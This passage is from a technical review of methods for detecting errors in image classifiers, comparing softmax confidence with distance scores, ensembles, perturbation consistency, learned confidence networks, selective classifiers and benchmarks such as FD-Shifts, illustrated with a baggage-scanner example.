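Across five networks and 77 conditions, CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 cases by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002. The gains were also small. The average AUROC gain for ViT-B/16 was 0.0008, which means that CANARY correctly ordered eight more of every 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. For EfficientNet-B4, it correctly ordered 88 more. The largest gain on any group of conditions was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R.

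The count of 382 is weaker evidence than it seems, because 375 of the 385 cases are artificial corruptions, many of them the same corruption at different strengths. A score that gives the MSP 95% of the weight can also hardly fall far below it. On ImageNet-R, the fDBD score, which estimates how far the features are from the boundary between classes, had a higher AUROC than CANARY on all five networks. But fDBD fell below the MSP in most other cases, once by 0.066, so CANARY is the safer choice for an operator who does not know what kind of shift to expect.

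CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and stores about 0.6 GB of reference data for ImageNet. It also requires access to the network's features and training images. It cannot catch an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. For example, if a laptop completely hides a knife, the image may look the same as one of a harmless bag with a laptop.

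### When adding distance makes detection worse

*ShiftGuard* reports the opposite result. Its author, Mitra Varun Gogulapati, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined the MSP with entropy, which gave an AUROC of 0.9235. Adding the distance to the centre of the predicted class lowered the AUROC to 0.8814. The distance alone reached 0.8224.

The harm was greatest among the most confident predictions. The 5,000 test images with the highest confidence under each score included 8 errors for entropy and 34 for the combination with distance. At 90% coverage, the counts were almost equal, at 281 and 286. The extra errors would therefore matter most in a security system that relied on its most confident predictions.

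The two methods differ in almost every part of the design:

| | CANARY | ShiftGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | to the 100th closest example of the predicted class | to the centre of the predicted class |
| Reference images | all correctly classified training images | 931 correctly classified images |
| Common scale | shares of correct predictions | standard deviations from the mean |
| Combination | one weight, chosen for the best AUROC | logistic regression, fitted to predict errors |
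| Test data | mostly shifted | clean |

Gogulapati suspects, but did not test, that the scaling and the regression caused much of the damage. Most of the network's MSPs were close to 1, with a mean of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.074. An MSP of 0.99 and one of 0.9999 are therefore only about an eighth of a standard deviation apart, and a modest difference in distance can outweigh that. CANARY's percentages spread these predictions out, so the same two might have values of m as different as 0.2 and 0.7. Logistic regression is also fitted to estimate the probability of an error accurately, not to rank predictions. CANARY's single weight can move towards 1 when the distance adds nothing.

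The two results conflict less than they seem to. Shin and Kim also tried CANARY on two networks trained on CIFAR-100, where distance alone was little better than chance and the average gains were only 0.0045 and 0.0011. On such small networks, distance may add little, and combining it poorly can then do harm. But *ShiftGuard* covers only one training run of one network, and nobody has compared the two designs on the same classifier.

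### Averaging several predictions

Another approach computes several predictions for the same image. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that have the same design but were trained from different random starting points. If five scanner networks give "clear" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 0.71, well below the first three. A five-member ensemble takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

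Test-time dropout needs only one network. It makes repeated predictions for the same input, switching off a different random part of the network each time. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) averaged 100 such predictions for each input, which takes about 100 times as much computation as running the network once.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) tested whether disagreement between ensemble members reveals uncertainty that a single network would miss, by comparing ensembles with larger single networks of similar performance. The larger networks offered the same benefits in uncertainty estimates and robustness, and the same was true of test-time dropout. On this view, ensembles help mainly because they are more accurate. Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*,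 examined nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging disagreement among large networks often lowered performance, while discouraging it often did no harm. Abe recommends combining stronger networks, even if they are more alike.

Rabanser and Papernot's improvement from averaging five networks may also partly come from higher accuracy. A larger network won't necessarily give the same improvement, however, because Galil and colleagues found little connection between a network's size and how well it ranks its errors.

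*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that scores measuring disagreement between ensemble members did not reliably help to detect out-of-distribution images at the scale of ImageNet. Averaging the members' own uncertainty scores did help, probably because the members make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions cannot cancel a mistake that all its members share. If no training image showed a ceramic knife, five models trained on those images may all give the label "clear" to a bag that contains one, and their agreement would not be evidence that the bag is safe.

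### Small changes to the input

Another way to get several predictions is to alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted label changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), Kalita and Singh tested six separate changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of changes that keep the label, and 1 minus the average change in the top probability. If five of the six changes keep the label and the top probability moves by 0.10 on average, the score is 0.87.

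The score seems promising, but Kalita and Singh prove a simple inequality that explains why it often adds nothing. A change can alter the label only if:

logit margin ≤ √2 × size of the movement in the logits

The size of the movement is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. Bag A from the last section has a logit margin of 1.5, so its label can change only if its logits move by at least 1.06. The smallest such movement lowers the "clear" logit by 0.75 and raises the "knife" logit by 0.75, which makes them equal.

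Whether the label changes therefore depends on the margin, which the operator already knows, and on how far the logits move. Consistency can add information only if, among images with the same logits, the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for correct ones. To test this, Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

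The consistency score did worse than the MSP in every family of networks tested. Across 16 pairings of an older network with a dataset, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the MSP. It needs seven predictions per image instead of one, and in practice it took 8 to 15 times as long. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, where silent errors are found, the share of changes that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508. The logit margin, which needs no extra predictions, reached 0.773 on the same set.

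As with ensembles, averaging the predictions worked better than measuring their disagreement. Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions for mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the confidence of this average had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the MSP. On another 13 networks, the two scores tied. Ensembles whose members shared one network and differed only in their last layer gained almost nothing (0.854 compared with 0.851). This suggests that the repeated predictions have to differ in more than the final step.

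Consistency did help when the logits themselves were corrupted, as in images with heavy noise. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blurring alone reached an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. But the operator has to know that noise is the problem. When Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score on other kinds of corruption and tested it on noise, the consistency measures improved AUROC by only 0.002.

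The inequality also leads to a probabilistic guarantee. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, Kalita and Singh computed √2 times the largest movement that any of the six changes caused, and they took the 951st smallest value as a cut-off. If a new image comes from the same source, the chance that its margin exceeds the cut-off and one of the changes still alters its label is at most 5%. About 23% of images had margins above the cut-off, and 98.9% of the predictions for them were correct, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The rule is a threshold on the margin, so it needs only one prediction per new image but ranks errors no better than the margin does.

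### The robust radius

The six changes above are arbitrary. The robust radius instead measures the smallest change that would alter the predicted label, where a change's size is the most it alters any pixel. Yan and Weng (2025) proposed it as a confidence score in *RAT*, reasoning that errors lie close to the boundary between classes. For one ResNet-18, the typical correct prediction had a radius about five times that of the typical wrong one.

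Computing the exact radius for a large network is impractical, so Yan and Weng estimate it. They find the direction that most quickly lowers the probability of the predicted class, then search for the smallest step in that direction that changes the label. This takes 25 runs of the network plus one backward pass, which computes how each pixel affects the output. A faster version takes two runs and one backward pass, and assumes that the logits change in proportion to the step size. For bag A, the logit for "clear" is 1.5 above "knife" and 3.5 above "gun". If a step of 0.001 narrows these gaps by 0.3 and 1.0, the estimated distances to the two boundaries are 0.005 and 0.0035. The estimated radius is the smaller distance, 0.0035, so the nearest boundary is the one with "gun", although "knife" has the higher logit.

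On CIFAR-10 images, the search processed 60 images a second, the faster version 825 and the MSP 952. The faster version had nearly the same AUROC as the search, 0.957 compared with 0.959.

Yan and Weng designed Radius Aware Training (RAT) to widen the difference in radius between correct and incorrect predictions. When the network classifies a training image correctly, RAT also trains the network on a slightly altered copy that is harder to classify, which pushes the boundary away from the image. For a misclassified image, RAT uses an altered copy that is easier to classify, which lets the image stay near the boundary. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, combining RAT with the radius gave an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.898 for the MSP with standard training. To catch 95% of the errors, an operator would have to reject 14% of the correct predictions instead of 59%.

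Much of that improvement does not depend on RAT's special treatment of misclassified images. The radius alone reached 0.926. Ordinary adversarial training, which makes every altered copy harder to classify, raised this to 0.955, and the remaining difference from RAT is smaller than the variation between runs.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with RAT had an AUROC of 0.847 with the radius, lower than the 0.864 for the MSP with standard training. Combining RAT with the MSP gave 0.868, but this gain of less than half a percentage point required 80 more rounds of training.

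### Learning to correct a frozen classifier

Qiu and Miikkulainen's method, RED, leaves the classifier alone and learns where its MSP is misleading. Each known example gets a target of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. RED then learns to predict the difference between this target and the MSP, and adds the predicted difference to the MSP of a new input:

score = MSP + predicted difference

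The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives more weight to known examples that resemble the new one. RED measures resemblance using both the input and the softmax probabilities. Suppose the scanner labels a bag "clear" with an MSP of 0.80, but only half of the similar bags with that MSP were clear. The predicted difference is then about −0.30 and the score about 0.50. If no known bag resembles the new one, the predicted difference is close to zero and the score stays near 0.80. The Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty estimate for its correction, which can flag unfamiliar inputs.

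Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 mostly small datasets. Their main measure was average precision, the share of flagged predictions that are real errors, averaged over thresholds. RED was significantly better than the MSP on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. By AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one. The improvement on images was modest, with average precision rising from 48.8% to 52.5% for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. They did not test RED on anything as large as ImageNet.

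RED needs some known errors. Its advantage over the MSP was greatest on datasets with few of them, which is encouraging for security work. But most of the errors an operator knows about are false alarms, which would give RED little information about missed weapons.

MACS, a multi-layer method by Capelli and colleagues, examines how a prediction develops inside the network. For each of several layers, it compresses the layer's output, sorts it into clusters learned from the training images, and looks up how often each cluster occurred with each class. This gives an estimate of the class probabilities at each layer, and the estimates together form a map of the computation. The confidence score is the similarity between this map and the average map of confident, correct predictions for the same class. If most layers in a baggage scanner's classifier favor "knife" and only the last few favor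 "clear", the map will differ from that of a typical clear bag, even if the MSP is high.

On CIFAR-100, MACS had a lower AUROC than the MSP for both networks Capelli and colleagues tested (0.83 vs. 0.87 for VGG16 and 0.87 vs. 0.90 for ViT-B/16). Its FPR95 was slightly better (63% vs. 65% for VGG16 and 55% vs. 57% for ViT-B/16). With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, MACS would let through about two fewer of every hundred errors.

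## Training methods developed on small datasets, and how they fare on larger ones

Radius Aware Training, from the last section, changes how the classifier is trained instead of computing a new score from an already trained one. Researchers proposed a series of such methods between 2019 and 2023 and tested most of them on small photographs in ten or a hundred classes. The reported gains are modest, and several shrink or disappear on larger or harder data.

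### The usual test datasets

| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 50,000 |

Researchers like small datasets mainly because there are far fewer pixels to process. A CIFAR image is about the size of a desktop icon, and one pass through ImageNet's training images covers more than 1,200 times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10's. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested their method on three networks and three datasets, with five runs of each combination, which meant training 45 networks with that method alone.

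Small test sets also make comparisons noisy. A network that is right on 95% of CIFAR-10's test images makes only 500 errors. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Moon and colleagues, the standard deviation of FPR95 between runs was often two percentage points or more, as large as some of the improvements papers report.

### ConfidNet

When a classifier makes a mistake, the MSP is the probability of the wrong class. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead using the true class probability, which is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Bag A from the earlier example has probabilities of 0.80 for "clear" and 0.18 for "knife", so its true class probability is 0.80 if the bag is clear and 0.18 if it holds a knife.

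When the true class probability is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. When it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because the most probable class always has at least 1/K. Right and wrong predictions can have the same true class probability only between those two values.

The catch is that nobody knows the true class when the scanner is in use. Corbière and colleagues therefore train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability:

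1. Train the classifier as usual, then freeze it.
2. Attach five small layers to the features that feed the classifier's last layer. They end in a single output between 0 and 1.
3. Train the new layers on the classifier's own training images, for which the true class is known.
4. Copy the classifier's earlier layers and adjust the copy to improve the confidence estimate. The original still makes the predictions, so they do not change.

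The loss is the average squared difference between ConfidNet's output ĉ and the true class probability c over the N training images:

loss = (1/N) Σ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)²

For VGG16, a 16-layer network, ConfidNet raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.915 to 0.921 and lowered FPR95 from 47.5% to 44.9%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.863 and FPR95 fell from 67.9% to 63.0%. The largest gain came on the easiest data, handwritten digits, where average precision in finding a very small network's errors rose from 38% to 57%. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), found that adding layers to ConfidNet made no difference.

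### Correctness Ranking Loss

Moon and colleagues estimated how hard each image was from how often the network classified it correctly during training. A network sees each training image hundreds of times and may sometimes misclassify it even if it gets it right in the end. In CIFAR-10, the images that the network nearly always got right tended to show a whole object against a plain background, while those it often got wrong tended to show part of an object or several unrelated objects.

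Let cᵢ be the share of passes in which the network classified image i correctly, and κᵢ its current confidence, such as the MSP. For two images with cᵢ greater than cⱼ, the Correctness Ranking Loss (CRL) is:

loss = max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ))

Suppose the scanner classified one bag correctly in 90% of passes and another in 60%, and its confidence is now 0.95 for the first and 0.85 for the second. The confidences should differ by at least 0.30 but differ by only 0.10, so the loss is 0.20. Training adds this to the ordinary loss, which pushes the two confidences apart. To keep the added computation negligible, the method pairs each image only with the next one in its batch, so a batch of 128 images has 128 pairs to compare instead of 8,128.

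CRL had a lower AURC than standard training in all nine combinations of network and dataset. In seven of them, it also had a lower AURC than test-time dropout, which took 50 predictions per image. With the DenseNet network on CIFAR-100, CRL reduced AURC from 0.072 to 0.062. Part of this drop came from an increase in accuracy from 75.4% to 76.8%, but excess AURC also fell, from 0.039 to 0.033.

An ordinary ensemble of five networks had a lower AURC than a single CRL network in all six CIFAR tests, but in none of the three SVHN tests. Adding CRL to an ensemble at full weight brought no gain on CIFAR-10. Moon and colleagues suspected that it made the members too alike, and halved its weight.

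### Networks with a built-in reject option

All the systems described so far train a classifier to label every input and then withhold some of its predictions. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) argued that training should take into account what share of inputs the network may skip. It compared this to an exam in which students choose five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics is likely to do better than one who studies all ten.

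SelectiveNet has three outputs that share the same earlier layers. One predicts the class, one decides whether to accept the prediction, and an auxiliary one also predicts the class but serves only in training. For a target coverage c, the loss for the first two is:

loss = selective risk + 32 × max(0, c − coverage)²

Selective risk is the average training loss on the accepted images. If the target is 80% and the network accepts only 70%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1², or 0.32. The total loss gives equal weight to the sum of selective risk and penalty, and to the auxiliary output's ordinary loss on all images. Without the auxiliary output, the network would settle on a subset of easy images before it had learned useful features, and might choose the wrong ones.

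On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's error rate at 90% coverage was 2.43%, compared with 2.89% for a standard network using MSP. On the 10,000 test images, SelectiveNet made 219 silent errors instead of 260. At 70% coverage, it made about 22 instead of 29.

Those figures come from a separate network trained for each coverage. An airport that hired enough officers to review more images would have to retrain its scanner to get the full benefit. The networks also missed their target coverage on new images, and one trained for 70% accepted 77%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by adjusting the threshold until the network accepted the intended share of a separate set of images, which don't need labels.

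*Deep Gamblers* (2019) treats classification as a bet. The network spreads its stake over the classes but can hold some of it back as a reserve, r. With p for the probability it gives the correct class, and o for the payoff on a winning bet, the loss is:

loss = −ln(p + r/o)

If o is 2 and the network puts 0.5 on "clear", 0.1 on "knife" and 0.4 in reserve, the loss is 0.36 if the bag is clear and 1.20 if it holds a knife. If the network had divided the reserve between the two classes in proportion to their probabilities, the losses would have been 0.18 and 1.79. Keeping a reserve lowers the loss when the network is wrong but raises it when the network is right, so it helps only when the network is unsure. In use, the system rejects inputs for which the reserve is large.

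In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) questioned whether these extra outputs were responsible for the gains. They trained networks with the special losses, then discarded the learned reject output and ranked the predictions by the MSP instead, which improved the results. They concluded that the gains had been wrongly attributed to the reject mechanisms and came from the losses producing better classifiers.

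### OpenMix

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, makes the network's mistakes harder to detect. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that it raised a WideResNet's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 30.2% to 38.8%. By their analysis, it packs the features of each class too tightly, much as label smoothing does, which erases the difference between easy and hard images.

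They changed two things. Outliers get a class of their own, labelled "reject", so the network no longer has to express doubt by flattening its other probabilities. This alone brought little gain, because a random photograph looks nothing like an image that the network is about to misclassify. OpenMix therefore blends each outlier with a training image, pixel by pixel, and blends the labels in the same proportions:

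mixed image = λ × training image + (1 − λ) × outlier

OpenMix blends training images with outliers in proportions λ and 1 − λ, and labels each blend in the same proportions. With λ = 0.7, a blend of a clear bag and an outlier gets the label 0.7 "clear" and 0.3 "reject". Training draws a new λ for each pair and minimises the ordinary loss on the training images plus a weighted loss on the blends. The blends are much closer to real borderline cases than the raw outliers are. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenMix improved detection of both errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) images without lowering accuracy.

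### Flat minima

In their 2022 work on calibration, Zhu and colleagues noticed that a network's ability to assign lower confidence to its errors than to its correct predictions can peak partway through training. In one run on CIFAR-10, AUROC, which measures this ability, fell in the last stages while accuracy was still rising. Stopping early would have kept the higher AUROC but lost much of the accuracy.

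Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to steer training toward a flat minimum, where the loss is low and stays low when the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) change slightly. At a sharp minimum, the same small change raises the loss steeply and turns some correct predictions into wrong ones. A correct prediction that survives such changes probably has a wide margin over the next class, so they guessed that flat minima would separate correct predictions from errors more clearly.

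Their method, FMFP, combines two existing techniques for finding flat minima:

- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It works out the correction needed there and applies it to the original weights. This takes two rounds of computation per step, so training costs about twice as much.
- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps a running average of the weights from successive stages of training and uses the average as the final network.

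The confidence score is still the MSP. Zhu and colleagues compared AUROC for three ways of training the same networks:

| Network and dataset | Standard | CRL | FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.938 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.949 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.872 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.895 |
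| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.878 |

FMFP ranked first in every comparison, but SAM or SWA alone often did nearly as well. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, each reached 0.937. SWA adds almost no computation, so it is the easier one to start with. In the 2024 extension, Zhu and colleagues also reported gains on data in which some classes are much rarer than others. Such data is closer to what weapon screening involves than CIFAR, whose classes are equal in size.

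### FD-Shifts

By 2022, papers had reported that most of these methods beat the MSP. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues doubted that these comparisons meant much in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). They built the FD-Shifts benchmark, which Traub and colleagues later used to argue for AUGRC, and raised three objections to the usual tests.

They first objected that four groups of researchers were working on the same problem without comparing their methods. Misclassification detection, selective classification, OOD detection and uncertainty estimation each had their own metrics and baselines. No study had tested ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a similar method by DeVries and Taylor together. The usual metric, AUROC, could also mislead. A new training method changes which images the network gets wrong, so each method is scored on a different set of errors. A method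 that made the classifier worse might get a higher AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

They also objected that tests covered few causes of failure. Most used images just like the training data, and OOD tests used only images from new classes. Neither kind of test covered a camera moved to a new site or a new variety of a familiar class.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests were the wrong measure of error detection because they checked whether a method flagged unusual images, regardless of whether the classifier had got them wrong. A method's score fell when it assigned high confidence to a correct prediction on an unusual image, and rose when it assigned high confidence to a wrong prediction on an ordinary one.

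FD-Shifts covers six datasets: SVHN, the two CIFAR sets, iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad groups) and CAMELYON (tissue samples that may contain tumours). It also tests on corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. The confidence scores include the MSP, entropy, the maximum logit, several scores based on test-time dropout, a Mahalanobis distance and the three learned methods. Jaeger and colleagues ranked these scores by AURC so that a method's effect on accuracy counted too.

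These are the results for convolutional networks, an older design than the Vision Transformer, on images like the training data. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better:

| Dataset | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, reserve | Deep Gamblers, MSP averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 54.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 7.05 |
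| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.29 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 4.63 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. ConfidNet was slightly better than the plain MSP on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where its inventors had tested it, but its AURC on iWildCam was more than twice that of the MSP. On both CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than the dropout average but a worse AURC, because training with dropout made the classifier itself more accurate.

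The last two columns support Feng and colleagues. Networks trained as Deep Gamblers did better with softmax confidence than with their own reserve on five of the six datasets. The comparison is not quite fair, because the softmax score also benefited from averaging 50 predictions.

CAMELYON is the exception to the general conclusion. ConfidNet's AURC there was half the MSP's, and the Deep Gamblers reserve did better still. On tissue from hospitals outside the training data, the reserve's AURC rose to 218, against 143 for the MSP and 132 for ConfidNet. ConfidNet beat the MSP in both tests, but results varied so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues trained ten networks instead of the usual five.

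When images of known classes changed in other ways, such as corruption in CIFAR or new varieties in BREEDS, softmax scores were again the best or close to it. Methods designed for OOD detection performed best only when the new images were unrelated to the original task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

The benchmark also revealed a flaw in how people compute the MSP. When one logit is far above the rest, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so all such predictions tie. This affected 82% of a Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 and lowered its AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Using 64-bit arithmetic restored it. Some published methods may therefore have outperformed the MSP only because of this rounding error. An operator with a very accurate classifier should check for it before adopting a more complex method.

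FD-Shifts did not include CRL, SelectiveNet, OpenMix or FMFP. Its conclusion is also consistent with the results for CRL and FMFP, because both change the training and then use softmax confidence as the score, whereas the methods that did badly in FD-Shifts replaced that score with a learned one.

### Do these methods need small datasets?

Researchers give four reasons, each partly true, why the training methods suit small datasets: they require retraining, they learn from errors that a well-trained network no longer makes, they need outlier images, and they need more compute as the dataset grows.

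Retraining is an obstacle mainly for people who did not build the classifier. A school that bought its detector cannot apply CRL, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, OpenMix or FMFP. ConfidNet leaves the classifier frozen but still needs access to its features and the training images. Developers don't have to start from random weights, since CRL and OpenMix worked on networks pre-trained on another dataset in the video experiments described below. A more recent proposal, covered in the next section, is to tune a large pre-trained model on a few labelled images per class.

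The shortage of errors is a problem for ConfidNet above all. Zhu and colleagues warned that it may fail when the classifier gets nearly every training image right. Corbière and colleagues had tried training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data, which the classifier had never seen, but the results mostly got worse. On handwritten digits, average precision fell from 57% to 33%, because the small held-out set contained no more errors than the full training set. On CIFAR-100 the change made almost no difference (73.7% and 73.9%). The classifier was right on 96% of its training images and 66% of the held-out ones, or very roughly 2,000 errors in either set.

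ConfidNet makes the shortage less severe by learning to predict the true class probability, which gives more information than a right-or-wrong label. For example, a value of 0.55 for a correct prediction shows that the classifier was unsure, while the label "correct" does not. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels instead, average precision on CIFAR-10 dropped from 49.9% to 48.0%.

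More data should also ease the shortage of errors to learn from. A classifier that is right on 95% of its training images makes 2,500 errors on CIFAR-10 and 64,000 on ImageNet. But correct predictions still far outnumber errors. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained confidence networks on ImageNet in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*. With several existing losses, including ConfidNet's, the networks tended to rate both correct and incorrect predictions as trustworthy, partly because of this imbalance. The imbalance would be far greater in weapon screening.

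CRL has a different weakness in that it would have little to rank when a model sees each image only a few times, as large models often do. It ranks images by how often the model classified them correctly during training. After 300 passes through the training data, that count can take any of 301 values, but after three passes it can take only four, and most images will share the highest.

Outliers are harder to collect when a classifier has more classes. For their CIFAR experiments, Zhu and colleagues used 300,000 random images after removing everything that belonged to a CIFAR class. This filtering is easy with ten classes and harder with 1,000. It is harder still for a bag scanner with a "clear" class, because nearly every ordinary bag belongs to that class. But the outliers don't have to be real photographs, as the video experiments show.

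Extra compute is the weakest of the four reasons. CRL adds one comparison per image, regardless of the number of classes, and stores one running count for each image. FMFP roughly doubles training compute at any scale. SelectiveNet's training compute is proportional to the number of coverages an operator wants, not to the number of classes. These are ordinary expenses for a company that can afford to train on ImageNet. It is harder to tell whether the improvement lasts until the end of training.

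### Results at larger scale

There is less evidence from ImageNet than from CIFAR, and it is less favorable to these methods. Yan and Weng's Radius Aware Training was tested on both, and its clear gain on CIFAR-10 almost vanished on ImageNet. ConfidNet and the Deep Gamblers reserve both did worse than the MSP on BREEDS, which consists of ImageNet photographs but has only 13 classes, making it a much easier task than ImageNet itself.

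One comparison offers a more encouraging hint about flat minima. In tests by Galil and colleagues, ViT-B/32-SAM, named partly for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), ranked its errors better than the more accurate EfficientNet-V2-XL. But the two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SAM. The ImageNet experiment in Zhu and colleagues' 2022 paper tested calibration methods, not FMFP.

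Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, provide a newer test, on video. They trained classifiers to recognise human actions from two inputs, the video frames and the optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Both parts of the network had already learned from a large video collection. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the MSP with standard training, two of the older methods, and their own method, ACR:

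| Dataset | MSP | CRL | OpenMix | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 29.6 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 115.0 | 107.4 | 112.1 | 103.3 |
| HAC | 42.9 | 36.5 | 35.4 | 27.4 |
| Kinetics-600 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 41.9 |

The gains from CRL and OpenMix carried over to three of the four datasets. On Kinetics-600, both did worse than standard training, mainly because they lowered the classifier's accuracy. Their AUROC was about the same as the MSP's or slightly better. The gains also depended on the network. When Liu and colleagues repeated the HMDB51 test with lighter networks, both methods had a worse AURC (33.2 for OpenMix and 37.1 for CRL) than standard training (31.8). CRL had a better AUROC than OpenMix, but it lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 82.6%.

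### Classifiers with several kinds of input

ACR, short for Adaptive Confidence Regularization, makes use of the fact that such a classifier can also predict from each input separately. Liu and colleagues noticed that when the combined prediction was wrong, its confidence was often lower than that of at least one input on its own. This happened much less often when the prediction was right. Their explanation is that the inputs conflict in the difficult cases. With s₁ and s₂ for the confidences from the separate inputs and s for the combined confidence, ACR adds this penalty during training:

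loss = ½ × [max(0, s₁ − s) + max(0, s₂ − s)]

If the video alone gives a confidence of 0.9, the motion alone 0.5 and the two together 0.7, the penalty is 0.10. The network can reduce the penalty by raising the combined confidence, but that would hide a conflict that helps to identify errors. It can also lower the video's confidence to 0.7, and Liu and colleagues argue that this is how training curbs an input that is confidently wrong. They support this argument more with results than with proof. On HMDB51, adding only the penalty raised AUROC from 0.883 to 0.903.

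The second part of ACR replaces OpenMix's outlier photographs with examples made from training clips. It swaps 32 to 256 of a clip's features between the two inputs and labels the result as a mixture of the true class and an extra "outlier" class. The more features it swaps, the larger the outlier class's share of the label. In use, the classifier ignores the extra class and computes the MSP over the real classes, much as Feng and colleagues recommended for networks with a reject output.

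Together, the two parts reached an AUROC of 0.920 on HMDB51. Setting random features to zero instead of swapping them gave 0.912, and replacing them with noise gave 0.908. The kind of outlier mattered less than having outliers at all. A developer without a collection of outlier images can therefore get much of the benefit by altering the features of ordinary images.

Some of the most striking figures are based on few errors. On HAC, with a test set of 218 clips, ACR cut FPR95 (the share of errors accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of correct predictions) from 66.7% to 39.4%, or from 26 of 39 errors to 13 of 33. On HMDB51, accepted errors fell from 63 of 121 to 47 of 112. On Kinetics-600, the largest of the four datasets, AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.890 and FPR95 fell from 61.3% to 55.9%, so the system would still accept more than half of its errors at the 95% threshold.

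## Error detection with large pre-trained models

The methods in the last section train a network on thousands of labelled images. A developer can instead start with a model already trained on hundreds of millions of images and adapt it with a few labelled examples per class, or none. This takes little enough training that researchers can test error detection on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The large gains on ImageNet have come from methods that learn from many labelled errors, while methods that need only a few examples have gained little.

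### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the usual starting point. It is a vision-language model, trained on images paired with captions from the internet. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

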